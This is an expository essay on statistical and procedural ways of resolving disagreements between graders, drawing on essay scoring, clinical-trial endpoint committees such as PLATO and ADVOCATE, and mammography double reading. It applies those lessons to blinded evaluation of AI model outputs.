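| Readers differ by 2 | 2 and 4 | 1.5 and 3.5 |
| Sum of squared errors | 2 | 2.5 |

In both cases, the sum of squares is 0.5 higher for the low average than for the right one. That makes the low average 0.6 times as likely as the right one, whether or not the readers agreed. If these assumptions held, an agency that averaged in a third score on 300 of 1,000 essays could choose the 300 at random and do just as well as if it chose them by how much the readers disagreed.

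### How many items a threshold flags

Two readers' scores differ with a standard deviation of σ√2, so the share of items with a gap larger than a threshold t is

f = 2[1 − Φ(t / (σ√2))]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the agency reads N items twice and the flagged ones a third time, it pays for N(2 + f) readings, against 3N for reading everything three times. With σ at 0.7 on a continuous scale:

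| Rule | Share flagged | Readings for 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Gap over 2 points | 4.3% | 2,043 |
| Gap over 1 point | 31% | 2,312 |
| Everything read three times | – | 3,000 |

Pennsylvania's any-difference rule, at 2.79 readings per essay, saves only 7% over reading everything three times.

Many graders use whole numbers, and rounding changes the shares. With the same σ, two whole-number grades differ about 63% of the time, and by two or more points about 15% of the time. *The Miscalculation of Interrater Reliability* (Szafran, 2017) reports similar figures from a university that scored student writing from 0 to 4 and called in a third rater when two scores differed by more than a point. One panel needed a third rater on 11% to 16% of assignments, depending on which quality of the writing was being scored, and another on 4% to 7%. The same calculation gives the raters' errors a standard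 deviation of about 0.7 in the first panel and 0.5 in the second.

Grading can be unreliable even when few assignments are flagged. The first panel needed a third rater on only 16% of assignments for "audience, context and purpose", yet the reliability of the original scores was 0.09. Reliability is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between assignments. If most assignments earn a 2 or a 3, raters will rarely be more than a point apart even when they are guessing.

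Readers may also learn to avoid scores that would trigger a third reading. Linacre (2002), in *Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement*, describes programs that retrain or dismiss judges whose scores too often differ by more than one category. The judges respond by conforming to an imagined consensus, so each score carries less independent information. If conformity produces a correlation of 0.5 between two readers' errors, with σ still at 0.7, the share of gaps over 2 points drops from 4.3% to 0.4%. The agency then pays for fewer third readings, but the squared error of the average score rises by half.

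### When flagging does help

Wide gaps become informative when some items are harder for every grader. Suppose that errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on four fifths of the items and 1.2 on the rest, or about 0.7 overall. If the evaluator re-reads every item with a gap over 1 point, 24% of the items get a third reading, and nearly half of those are hard ones. Averaging in the new scores achieves 39% of the reduction in squared error that would come from re-reading every item. With a 2-point threshold, the evaluator re-reads only 5% of the items, 93% of them hard, and gets 14% of the reduction. Each of those readings reduces squared error almost three times as much, on average, as a third reading of a randomly chosen item.

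Blunders have a similar effect. Suppose that one reader misses by three points on 5% of the essays, on top of the usual errors. A 2-point threshold flags 8% of all essays, including 84% of those with a blunder, and half of the flagged essays contain one. A 1-point threshold flags 98% of the essays with a blunder, but it also flags so many others that only one in seven flagged essays contains one. The better threshold depends on how serious a missed blunder is.

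Readers may also differ in how reliable they are, as *Estimating the Intra-Rater Reliability of Essay Raters* (2017) stresses. It estimates each reader's reliability from the correlations among three readers who scored the same essays, assuming that they share an idea of what a good essay is:

reliability of reader 1 = r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃

If the correlations are .72, .63 and .56, the three reliabilities are .81, .64 and .49. A gap between the strongest and weakest readers is more likely to come from the weakest one's error, so it makes sense to give the strongest reader's score more weight. Weighting their two scores 82 to 18 instead of equally cuts the squared error by 40%. Averaging all three readers' scores equally cuts it by 36% and requires another reading.

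### Three triggers on one set of AI grades

Evaluators of AI outputs can choose among the same triggers: any difference, scores that aren't adjacent, or a difference that changes a decision. Çögenli (2026), in *Visible AI assistant outputs in psychosocial risk management*, used the third. Çögenli's benchmark tests whether five chatbots give usable advice on workplace hazards such as overwork and bad management. It has 60 conversations of four tasks each, and two raters scored each task from 1 to 3. Çögenli then sorted each conversation into one of three profiles: usable, mixed or problematic support.

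The raters differed on 87 of the 240 task scores. These disagreements changed the overall profile in 24 conversations. Çögenli re-examined the 61 differing scores in those conversations and left the other 26 as they were. This table compares that choice with the other triggers.

| Trigger | One whole-number grade, σ = 0.7 (calculated) | Pennsylvania essays | Çögenli's task scores |
|---|---|---|---|
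| Any difference | 63% | 79% | 87 of 240 (36%) |
| Scores not adjacent | 15% | – | 1 of 240 (0.4%) |
| Difference that changes the decision | depends on the pass mark | 18% | 61 of 240 (25%) |

Sending only non-adjacent scores to another reading would have caught few disagreements here, because the only non-adjacent scores on a three-point scale are 1 and 3. The benchmark reports that 99.6% of scores were within a point of each other, but weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalizes larger gaps more, was only about 0.37. The right threshold in points depends on the length of the scale, so an evaluator can't carry it over from a six-point essay scale to a three-point rubric.

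A weakness of the decision-based trigger in this case was that it depended on judgment, since Çögenli's profiles came from a holistic reading of the four tasks. Pennsylvania's pass mark, by contrast, is a sum, so anyone can check whether a split changes the result. Çögenli, the first rater, also settled the disputes, with both sets of scores in view. All 12 Gemini conversations were in dispute because the second rater had been stricter, mainly on two of the four tasks. All 12 ended in the top band, which put Gemini level with ChatGPT and Claude. An outside adjudicator would have made this result more convincing.

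### Tolerances and tie rules

A tolerance is a difference small enough to let stand, the opposite of a trigger. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review advice that GPT-4o gave to clinicians in 16 Kenyan clinics. They used a tolerance of one step to decide which physicians were fit to grade, not when to adjudicate. Each physician first graded 30 practice records, for which four of the study's authors had agreed on reference grades. Physicians qualified if all their grades were within one step of the reference and at least half matched it exactly. All of them qualified.

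The tolerance applied only between grades with similar meanings. On the severity of possible harm, a physician could write "moderate" where the reference was "low", or "life-threatening" where it was "severe", but could not choose either of the two higher grades where the reference was one of the two lower ones. This is better than counting the steps between grades, because confusing a moderate harm with a severe one matters more than confusing a low harm with a moderate one.

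On another scale, which ran from "entirely" through "mostly" and "somewhat" to "not at all", the tolerance suited the published results less well. When the reference was "mostly", the authors accepted "somewhat" and rejected "entirely". Yet their headline figure, that 97% of responses addressed the patient's clinical problem, counts "entirely" and "mostly" together. Accepting "somewhat" in place of "mostly" could therefore change the figure, while accepting "entirely" could not.

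In the main study, most records had only one physician grader, and a random 10% had a second to measure agreement. One physician flagged 10 of the 37 responses judged to raise major safety concerns, and a later audit found that many of the 37 were judgment calls. Sending all 37 to a second physician would have increased the amount of reading by only 2.5%.

An evaluator can also resolve splits by a fixed rule, with no extra reading. Aydin, Coşkun and Hamal (2026), in *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, asked three experts to rate 85 exam questions and compared three language models with the result. They used the majority grade if there was one. If all three experts differed, they used the lower grade, to avoid overstating the question's quality. All three differed on 17 questions when rating the level of thinking required, and on 49 when rating, from 1 to 5,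 how well the question matched its learning goal.

So the tie rule set most of the grades on that second measure. If "lower" means the lowest of the three, each of those 49 grades is at least one point below the middle expert's, which lowers the average across all 85 questions by nearly 0.6 points. A model that always matched the middle expert would then look too generous. The models' median ratings were 3, 4 and 5, against 3 for the experts, so part of the models' apparent leniency may come from the rule.

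Resolving ties to the lower grade makes sense when overrating an item does more harm than underrating it, as with advice that might injure a patient. It makes less sense when the grades measure whether a model agrees with experts, because a bias in either direction distorts the result. The middle grade would have been a better choice here and also needs no extra reading.

### Is it fair to re-read only some items?

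Measurement Inc. illustrates its objection to partial re-reading with two students, Casey and Leila, who write answers of similar quality. Casey's answer is among the 20% that get a second reader. The two readers give it a 0 and a 1, and a supervisor settles on 1. Leila's answer gets only one reader, who gives it a 0. If every reader, including supervisors, wrongly gives such an answer a 0 one time in five, Leila's risk of an undeserved 0 is 20% and Casey's is about 10%.

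This is a good argument against resolving splits in a random sample. It is weaker against Pennsylvania's design, which gives every essay two readings and applies the same trigger to all of them, so students face the same procedure even though some essays get more attention. A program can even start with one reading. *Evaluating Targeted Double Scoring for the Performance Assessment for School Leaders* (Miao, Sinharay and colleagues, 2023) describes a licensing test in which a response gets a second rating only if the first falls in a range where another rating would make the pass/fail decision considerably more reliable. The paper found the current ranges effective. This rule also treats everyone alike, but if the only reader mistakenly scores a good response far below the range, the response doesn't get a second reading.

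Measurement Inc. suggests resolving every response or adjusting the scores statistically for differences between raters. When two scores clearly indicate an error, a program can also discard both and score the response again in the usual way.

A developer comparing AI models will raise its own model's score if it re-checks only the answers that model failed, just as Pennsylvania's 21-to-24 rule passed more essays. Re-checking narrow passes as well as narrow failures, for every model, removes that advantage.

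## Clinical trials: blinded committees that re-judge outcomes

A doctor testing a new drug may hope it works, whereas an essay reader usually has no stake in which students pass. In an *open-label* trial, the doctor also knows which patients are taking the drug. If one of them arrives with chest pain and a borderline blood test, that knowledge can sway the doctor's judgment of whether it was a heart attack. Many large trials therefore have an *endpoint committee*, a group of specialists who judge the outcomes again without knowing who received which treatment.

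### How a case reaches a verdict

The local hospital doctor (the *site assessor*) reports a suspected event. Trial staff collect the patient's notes, scans and test results, translate them if necessary, and remove anything that reveals the treatment. Committee members separately compare this file with a written definition, which might state how far a blood marker must rise for the event to count as a heart attack. Usually two members judge each case and a third breaks the tie if they differ (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017, *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*). Other committees send disagreements to the chair or discuss them in a meeting.

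Trials vary a good deal in how they handle disagreements between adjudicators. Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022), in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, build on their earlier review of 15 stroke trials with 69,560 participants. Five of those trials sent disagreements to a further adjudicator and four settled them by consensus. Another four had only one adjudicator per case, so no disagreement could arise.

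All 15 hid each patient's treatment from the committee, but only six are known to have hidden the site doctor's verdict as well. Hiding the treatment keeps members from favoring one group of patients. Hiding other people's verdicts, including those of fellow members, guards against members anchoring on them.

The dossier also limits what a committee can judge. In one stroke trial that measured disability, the committee agreed with the site assessors on 63% of patients when it used phone recordings and 87% when it used video.

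### The ratio of odds ratios

The largest comparison of committees with site doctors is *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues, 2016), a review for Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence. It covers 47 trials with 275,078 patients in which both had judged the same subjective yes-or-no outcome. For each trial, the reviewers calculated the drug's effect as an odds ratio, once from the site doctors' verdicts and once from the committee's, and divided the first by the second.

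An invented trial with 1,000 patients in each group shows what the resulting number means.

| | Events on the drug | Events on placebo | Odds ratio | Site odds ratio ÷ committee odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site doctors | 80 | 100 | 0.78 | – |
| Committee that rejects a tenth of the events in each group | 72 | 90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Committee that finds 10 events on the drug that the sites missed | 90 | 100 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

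A ratio below 1 means the site doctors' verdicts made the drug look better than the committee's did. A ratio of 1.00 means the two sets of verdicts give the same estimated effect, even if the committee overturned many individual verdicts.

Across the 47 trials, the ratio was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04). The stroke review, which divided the effects in the same order, found a ratio of 1.02 (0.95 to 1.09). In that review, the odds that a patient had a recorded event were 9% lower after adjudication, but the reduction was similar in both groups, as in the second row of the table.

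Ndounga Diakou and colleagues separated trials in which site doctors knew the treatment from trials in which they did not, because the average could hide a difference between the two groups.

| Site doctors | Cases the committee judged | Trials | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the treatment | Any | 35 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |
| Knew the treatment | Only events the site doctors had identified | 10 | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |
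| Knew the treatment | Events identified independently of the site doctors | 2 | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12) |

The 0.76 is in the direction expected if doctors who know the treatment favor the new drug, but it rests on two trials, and its interval runs from a large exaggeration to a small understatement. The 1.11 is in the opposite direction. The review reports a significant difference among the three groups (P = 0.03), but a rough test on the published intervals gives about 0.16, and Godolphin and colleagues quote 0.07 for the link with blinding. The evidence that committees matter more in open-label trials is therefore suggestive at best. The stroke review found no such link, though strokes are harder to misjudge than many outcomes. In cancer trials, *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* found that local investigators slightly overestimated the effect on how long patients lived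 without their disease getting worse, but did not overestimate how often tumors shrank.

Both reviews depend on trials that kept and shared both sets of verdicts. The stroke review found 89 eligible trials and obtained data from 15. Comparing the two sets also cannot measure what Godolphin and colleagues call a "policing effect", where site doctors judge more carefully because they know a committee will check their work. If a committee improves the site verdicts this way, the two sets will match and the committee will look unnecessary.

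### Random mistakes and one-sided mistakes

Random mistakes by site doctors mostly shrink the apparent effect of a drug. If φ is the share of non-events that assessors wrongly call events and θ is the share of real events that they miss, then

observed difference = true difference × (1 − φ − θ)

Kahan and colleagues give the example of a drug that lowers the event rate by 20 percentage points. If both error rates are 5%, the trial will show 18 points on average, and if both are 15%, it will show 14.

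The same formula shows why it matters which cases reach the committee. Ten of the 15 stroke trials sent it only the events that sites reported, which is cheaper. Suppose every assessor has error rates of 10% and makes mistakes independently.

| Procedure | Non-events called events | Events missed | How a true 20-point difference appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site doctor | 10% | 10% | 16 points |
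| Committee member re-judges only the events the site doctor reports | 1% | 19% | 16 points |
| Majority of three, all patients | 2.8% | 2.8% | 18.9 points |

Re-judging only the reported events removes most false alarms but nearly doubles the misses, because a case counts only if both people call it an event. With equal error rates, the gain and the loss cancel exactly. Kahan and colleagues advise against this design unless sites refer cases at the slightest suspicion, but they measure the treatment effect as a difference in percentage points. Missing the same share of events in both groups leaves a ratio unchanged, so this cheaper design is more defensible in trials that report ratios and have few events.

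Deciding by a majority of three assessors takes an average of 2.18 judgments per patient, because the third assessor is needed only for the 18% of patients on whom the first two disagree. The method's advantage shrinks as the assessors' mistakes become more alike, and disappears if they always make the same ones.

Mistakes that favor one treatment are much more likely to change a trial's result than random mistakes. Using data from five stroke trials, Godolphin and colleagues simulated site doctors who misjudged patients in favor of one treatment, and found that misclassifying about 2% to 6% of participants was enough to change a trial's result. When the mistakes were random, doctors in a typical trial of 5,000 patients could misclassify 65% of events before a significant effect disappeared. Godolphin and colleagues note that no stroke trial has yet produced evidence of bias large enough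 to change its conclusions.

### The case for a committee and its price

Regulators in the United States and Europe recommend committees to make verdicts uniform across a trial. Without a committee, hundreds of hospitals in the same trial would each define a heart attack slightly differently. According to *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials*, regulators assume that central review makes results more credible and filters out spurious events. Committees also help trial managers find hospitals that need more training.

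Adjudication is most needed when the question is a matter of opinion. In one stroke trial, site doctors and adjudicators found serious adverse events in almost the same number of patients (1,031 and 1,022). But they agreed only 54% of the time (weighted kappa 0.31) on how likely it was that the treatment had caused each event.

But adjudication can be expensive. Godolphin and colleagues estimated that it cost between £2,733 and £135,627 per trial in nine stroke trials, or about £2,300 for each decision that the committee changed. The committee for ADVANCE, a large diabetes trial, likely cost more than a million dollars, according to *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process on the Results*. Most of the money went to gathering more data from hospitals, translating documents, paying adjudicators and coordinating the work. The committee had no discernible effect on the main findings, and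 it slightly reduced the trial's statistical power by discarding a few events. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process*, on a trial of 4,881 patients with minor strokes or warning strokes, also found little gain and attributed this to good concealment of the treatment and good training at the sites. For a trial like that, checking a random sample of verdicts would probably be enough.

### PLATO: the committee's count and the doctors' count

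A committee can decide the result of a particular trial, even though committees make no difference on average. The PLATO trial compared two drugs that prevent blood clots, the new ticagrelor and the older clopidogrel, in 18,624 patients with heart attacks or unstable angina. Its main endpoint was death from vascular causes, heart attack or stroke. A 51-member committee, which was not supposed to know which drug each patient was taking, reviewed more than 10,000 events.

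The trial's investigators published both heart attack counts in *Ticagrelor Effects on Myocardial Infarction and the Impact of Event Adjudication* (Mahaffey, Held and colleagues, 2014). The hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in the two groups, and a value below 1 favors ticagrelor.

| | Ticagrelor | Clopidogrel | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heart attacks, site doctors | 580 | 618 | 0.88 (0.78 to 1.00) |
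| All heart attacks, committee | 610 | 689 | 0.84 (0.75 to 0.95) |
| FDA records, before adjudication | 504 | 548 | – |
| FDA records, after adjudication | 504 | 593 | – |

*Doubts over landmark heart drug trial* (Doshi, 2024), an investigation for the medical journal *The BMJ*, reported the counts from the records of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. Critics of PLATO often cite them because the committee added 45 heart attacks on clopidogrel and none on ticagrelor. The counts of 504 and 593 match the numbers of heart attacks that entered the main endpoint. Among all heart attacks, the committee added a net 30 on ticagrelor and 71 on clopidogrel, which is still lopsided.

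*Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results* (Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues, 2025) reports a hazard ratio of 0.84 and a clearly significant benefit on the main endpoint using the committee's verdicts, but a hazard ratio of 0.92 with a P value of 0.095 using the site doctors' verdicts. By the usual standard, the trial would have failed if it had relied on the doctors' verdicts.

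The imbalance could have an innocent explanation, because the committee also searched blood tests for heart attacks that nobody had reported. If clopidogrel patients really had more heart attacks, doctors would have missed more of them. But at the committee's own rates, the 101 extra heart attacks should have split about 47 to 54, and the actual split was 30 to 71. However, these are net figures, and the committee may have made hundreds of additions and removals to reach them. With 400 changes, chance alone would move the difference between the groups by about 20 in either direction, so the observed difference of 41 would be unusual but not extraordinary.

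Serebruany and colleagues obtained the FDA's adjudication data through a lawsuit. The committee had departed from the site verdict on 211 of the 1,878 events in the main endpoint, with 139 changes favoring ticagrelor and 72 favoring clopidogrel. They put the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 485 trillion, while a simple coin-toss calculation gives about 1 in 200,000. But a coin toss is the wrong model if one drug truly prevents more events, and the critics examined many comparisons. Across all 10,704 adjudicated events, mismatches divided fairly evenly, with 2,706 favoring ticagrelor and 2,535 favoring clopidogrel.

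Doshi also found an imbalance among 20 deaths whose cause the committee could not agree on. Seventeen of the patients were on clopidogrel and three on ticagrelor. The trial recorded a cause for each death anyway, and in six cases this changed whether the death counted toward the main endpoint, always in ticagrelor's favor.

Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Serebruany brought a whistleblower lawsuit against ticagrelor's manufacturer, AstraZeneca, and one coauthor, Thomas Marciniak, had opposed the drug's approval as an FDA reviewer. Mahaffey and Held, who led the adjudication committee, also co-wrote the investigators' paper. Held's *When do we need clinical endpoint adjudication in clinical trials?* (2018) describes the aim of such committees as consistent and accurate results. The US Justice Department investigated and closed the case in 2014, and a spokesperson later told Doshi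 that the allegations "lacked sufficient merit". Serebruany and colleagues concede that they have no proof that the committee knew which treatment patients received. They also accept that biased adjudication would not explain the lower rate of death from any cause on ticagrelor (4.5% against 5.9%), since counting those deaths does not require judging their cause, though critics dispute some of the death records too.

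The most useful next step would be for a new panel to re-judge the 211 changed cases, mixed with unchanged ones, from the original dossiers. Counts can show that the changes were lopsided but not whether they were wrong.

### ADVOCATE: who chose the cases to re-judge

Regulators object to how cases in the ADVOCATE trial returned to adjudication. The trial tested avacopan, sold as Tavneos, as a treatment for a rare disease of the small blood vessels, and supported the drug's US approval in 2021. In April 2026 the FDA proposed withdrawing that approval. It says that the original analysis did not show that the drug worked, that staff who knew which treatment each patient had received then changed the results, and that the company did not disclose the original analysis.

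According to the *Autoimmune Drug Development Report*, a newsletter that quotes the FDA's notice, staff sent the chair of the adjudication committee files on nine patients, three of them in the control group. The FDA argues that none of these three could have affected the claim that avacopan was superior, because two had left the trial early and the third had taken steroids that ruled out remission. Only the patients on avacopan could change the result. Even a chair who didn't know the treatments and judged all nine files perfectly would have tilted the result, because the people who chose the files knew which way each one could move it.

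The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the trial's main paper in June 2026. *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol* (Kansteiner, 2026) reports that the EU revoked the drug's authorization in August. The UK regulator, the MHRA (2026), concluded that the trial can no longer be relied on to show that the drug works. Amgen (2026), which owns the drug's developer, is contesting the FDA's proposal and paid the Duke Clinical Research Institute to re-judge the outcomes without knowing which treatment each patient received. Blinded re-judging is the right remedy for biased adjudication if the underlying patient records are sound.

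### Recording doubt

A committee usually has to return a yes or a no. The biostatistician Frank Harrell argues in *Adjudication and Statistical Efficiency* that this wastes information. He recommends as many members as feasible, working as independently as possible, with each recording the probability that the event occurred. The analysis then uses the average. Suppose three members judge two patients:

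| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average | Majority of yes/no votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 | No |
| Patient B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Yes |

By majority vote, B had the event and A did not, although the members together think A's case is stronger. Harrell ranks four methods from most to least informative: the average probability, that average converted to a yes or no, the share of yes votes, and the majority vote. The order of the middle two is debatable, because with many members the share of yes votes preserves gradations that are lost when a single cutoff is applied to the average.

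If a later analysis needs a yes or no for each patient, Harrell suggests creating several copies of the data. A patient with a 0.6 probability of having the condition counts as having it in about six copies out of ten. The results are combined across the copies, so they don't depend on a single arbitrary ruling.

This depends on members meaning the same thing by 0.6, so they need training and checks against cases with known outcomes. Kahan and colleagues also see little benefit beyond three assessors, whereas Harrell wants as many as feasible. With independent error rates of 10%, moving from three assessors to five cuts the majority's error rate from 2.8% to 0.9%. More members always help if their errors are independent, but each added pair helps less than the last, so the right number depends on how much each judgment costs. On whether members should meet as a group or judge separately,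 Kahan and colleagues would choose whichever method makes fewer errors, while Harrell's advice favors averaging separate judgments.

### Hiding which model produced an answer

AI evaluators should hide which system wrote each output for the same reason that trials hide the treatment. A developer's employees may hope that its new model wins, and outside experts may have a favorite. Removing model names, logos and phrases in which a model identifies itself is easy, but hiding its style is harder. Later studies linked ticagrelor to more breathlessness, so a detailed patient dossier could in principle have hinted at which drug the patient took. A model's favorite headings or turns of phrase could likewise hint at which model wrote an output. Evaluators can test the blinding by asking graders to guess the source of each output and checking whether they do better than chance.

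ADVOCATE shows that the people who choose which grades to reopen also need to be blinded to the source of each output. The simplest safeguard is to fix the rule for reopening grades before anyone sees the scores and have a script apply it to every model's outputs.

The null averages from medicine suggest that re-judging every output may add little when an evaluator only wants to rank two models and the graders don't know which is which. Random mistakes then affect both models alike, and the money is better spent on more test items, as with the Pennsylvania essays. The averages are less reassuring for an evaluator who reports how often a model gives dangerous advice. Committees in the stroke trials lowered the recorded number of events without changing the comparison between treatments, and re-judging would shift a model's failure rate in the same way.

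Getting the same trial result from two sets of grades is no evidence that the individual grades are right. *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* reports that local and central assessors gave different disability scores to 25.8% of patients in a stroke trial, yet the trial found no clear effect of any of its three treatments with either set of scores. Those scores would be adequate for comparing treatments but a poor reference standard for an LLM judge, because developers would check the judge patient by patient against grades that a second assessor would often have changed.

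## Breast screening: whether a later reader should see the earlier reads

Unlike most trial committees, breast screening programmes learn, at least in part, which of their verdicts were right, because a cancer that the readers missed is often found within a few years. Their records can therefore help show whether a reader should see an earlier reader's decision.

### Double reading

In most European programmes, two radiologists examine each woman's *mammograms* (X-ray images of the breasts) and decide whether to *recall* her for more tests. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) describe the options when they disagree. The programme can recall the woman if either reader says so, but this is bound to cause more false alarms. To limit these, the two readers can discuss the case until they reach a consensus, or a third reader can arbitrate.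 Programmes also combine these methods. In the Netherlands, one of the two radiologists looks at a split case again, and a third may then make the final decision (Gommers, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, 2026).

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, measured what a second reader adds when either reader can decide to recall a woman. In 99,013 Dutch screens, the first reader's recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. Second readers, who had not seen those decisions, made 612 additional recalls, which led to 82 more. About 13% of the additional recalls turned out to be cancer, compared with 21% of the first reader's. Arbitration is meant to prevent recalls of women without cancer.

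Researchers score a screening programme by its sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found. The rest are *interval cancers*, which appear after a negative result and before the next screening. Dutch screening now finds about 6,300 cancers a year, and doctors diagnose another 2,200 within two years of a negative result. Some interval cancers grow after the screening or don't show up on the image, and Gommers cites estimates that readers missed only 14% to 35% of all interval cancers. Sensitivity is an imperfect measure, but it doesn't depend on whether the readers agreed.

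### When the second reader sees the first result

Radiologists in the south of the Netherlands compared the two ways of reading in 84,927 screening examinations between 2009 and 2011. The second reader could see the first reader's decision only in alternate months. The programme recalled every woman on whom the two readers disagreed. A third radiologist later judged those cases, so the team could work out what effect arbitration would have had.

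| Second reader | Rule for splits | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recalled women who had cancer | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Recall | 3.4% | 7.5 | 22.3% | 83.2% |
| Sees first result | Recall | 2.8% | 6.6 | 23.2% | 76.0% |
| Blind | Third reader decides | 2.2% | 6.8 | 31.2% | 76.0% |
| Sees first result | Third reader decides | 2.3% | 6.3 | 27.5% | 72.7% |

By a rough calculation, the two readers disagreed on 1.9% of screens when the second reader read blind and on 0.8% when the second reader saw the first result. When the programme recalled every woman whose readers disagreed, this drop in disagreement lowered sensitivity by seven percentage points. Blind reading with arbitration had the same sensitivity as informed reading without arbitration, and recalled about a fifth fewer women.

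For every 1,000 women, arbitration after blind reading would have spared about 12 a recall but missed 0.7 cancers, or one cancer for every 17 women spared. Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues (2004), in *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands*, had already warned that an arbitration panel may not catch every malignant lesion. Arbitrating fewer disagreements may avoid most of these misses. Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues (2015), in *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, found that arbitrating only disagreements over low-suspicion findings lowered recalls without lowering cancer detection or sensitivity.

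The largest study, *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021), analyzed data on 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres, all of which arbitrated disagreements between readers. The reading software could hide the first reader's decision from the second, and did so for about a third of the women. The first two rows below are estimates for women attending their first screening.

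| | Second reader blind | Second reader sees first result |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader recalls, if the first did | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Second reader recalls, if the first did not | 2.33% | 2.32% |
| Women recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Sensitivity | 82.4% | 82.6% |

Radiologists call this copying *alliterative error*. When both readers recall a woman, her case usually does not go to arbitration, so a second reader who goes along with a doubtful recall removes the check on it. About 3 more women per 1,000 were recalled without arbitration when the second reader could see the first result.

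Some of the difference in recalls has a cause other than copying. First readers had no earlier decision to copy, but they also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind (5.09% against 5.35%). This gap is more than half as large as the gap among second readers (4.73% against 5.18%). Centres that used blinding may have had better readers, or first readers may have judged differently when they knew a colleague would see their decision. Six centres that used both blinded and unblinded second reading showed a similar drop in recalls, which makes differences between centres a less likely explanation.

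English second readers copied recalls but not decisions to clear a woman. Dutch second readers seem to have copied both, since they added fewer recalls when they could see the first result. English readers may have been more willing to disagree because a lone recall only sent the woman's images to arbitration, whereas in the Netherlands it sent her to hospital. Blinding improved the process in both countries, mainly by finding more cancers in the Netherlands, where every split led to a recall, and mainly by preventing false alarms in England, where a third reader decided.

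Blinding cannot help when two independent readers make the same mistake. Some centres therefore also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall. Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues, in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting* (2022), describe a breast unit in Bath that discusses every proposed recall at a weekly meeting. Of 395 patients discussed in 18 months, the unit cleared 183 and recalled 212, of whom 51 had cancer. Only follow-up of the 183 could show how many were correctly cleared.

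### What an adjudicator gains and loses by looking

These results are about second readers, who can hide a disagreement by copying the first reader, so that the case never goes to adjudication. An adjudicator comes in after the disagreement has been recorded, so seeing the earlier grades cannot hide it. The initial graders should therefore always work without seeing each other's grades, but it is less clear whether the adjudicator should also be blind to them.

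Seeing the earlier reads helps the adjudicator mainly by showing where to look. In the fever example, the note "the last line offers to calculate the dose" directs the adjudicator to a sentence that one physician may have skimmed and that a blind adjudicator could skim too. Seeing the reads also saves time, because checking two arguments is often quicker than starting from scratch.

If the choice is "met" or "not met", an adjudicator who knows that two graders differed already knows that one gave each answer, so seeing the grades alone adds almost nothing. Hiding them conceals only who gave which grade and why. An adjudicator who knows the graders' names can be led to defer to the more senior one. Their reasons can contain useful evidence, but they can also be persuasive without it.

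Experiments with AI advice show how strongly advice can sway a reader, because the researcher can choose when it is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

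Gommers's experiment showed a similar pattern with a real AI system. Nine radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without its help. The experiment measured AUC, which here is the chance that a reader rates a random cancer as more suspicious than a random normal image. On the 102 images where the AI performed well, its help raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97. On the 48 where it performed badly, the AUC fell from 0.38 to about 0.22. Hiding the AI's marks on suspicious regions until the radiologist clicked a button made no difference. But the AI's overall suspicion level was on screen from the start, so the experiment did not test whether hiding that level would help.

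Eye tracking in another of Gommers's experiments suggests why AI support can both help and harm. With it, radiologists searched less of the breast and spent longer on regions with real lesions. This is efficient when the AI points to the right place, but it makes radiologists less likely to find something elsewhere.

### A blind grade first, then the earlier grades

An adjudicator can keep much of the benefit of both approaches by working in two steps.

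1. The adjudicator grades the item without seeing the earlier grades, and records a grade, a reason and a level of confidence. Some agreed items go into the same batch, so that receiving an item doesn't reveal that it split.
2. The software locks that grade and then shows the earlier grades and reasons, in random order and without names. The adjudicator may revise, but must give a reason that refers to the item itself.

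Suppose an adjudicator marks the fever answer "not met" and then reads the note about its last line. Having overlooked that line is a good reason to change the grade. But an adjudicator who had already read it and thought the offer came too late has learned nothing new, and should not switch just because a colleague disagrees.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists rated mammograms alone, reassessed them with an AI's output, and explained their changes. When they changed a rating, the reasons were fairly evenly divided among a finding they had overlooked, greater trust in the AI than in their own judgment, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. An evaluator who sees many changes based on trust can fall back on the blind grades, which are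 still on file.

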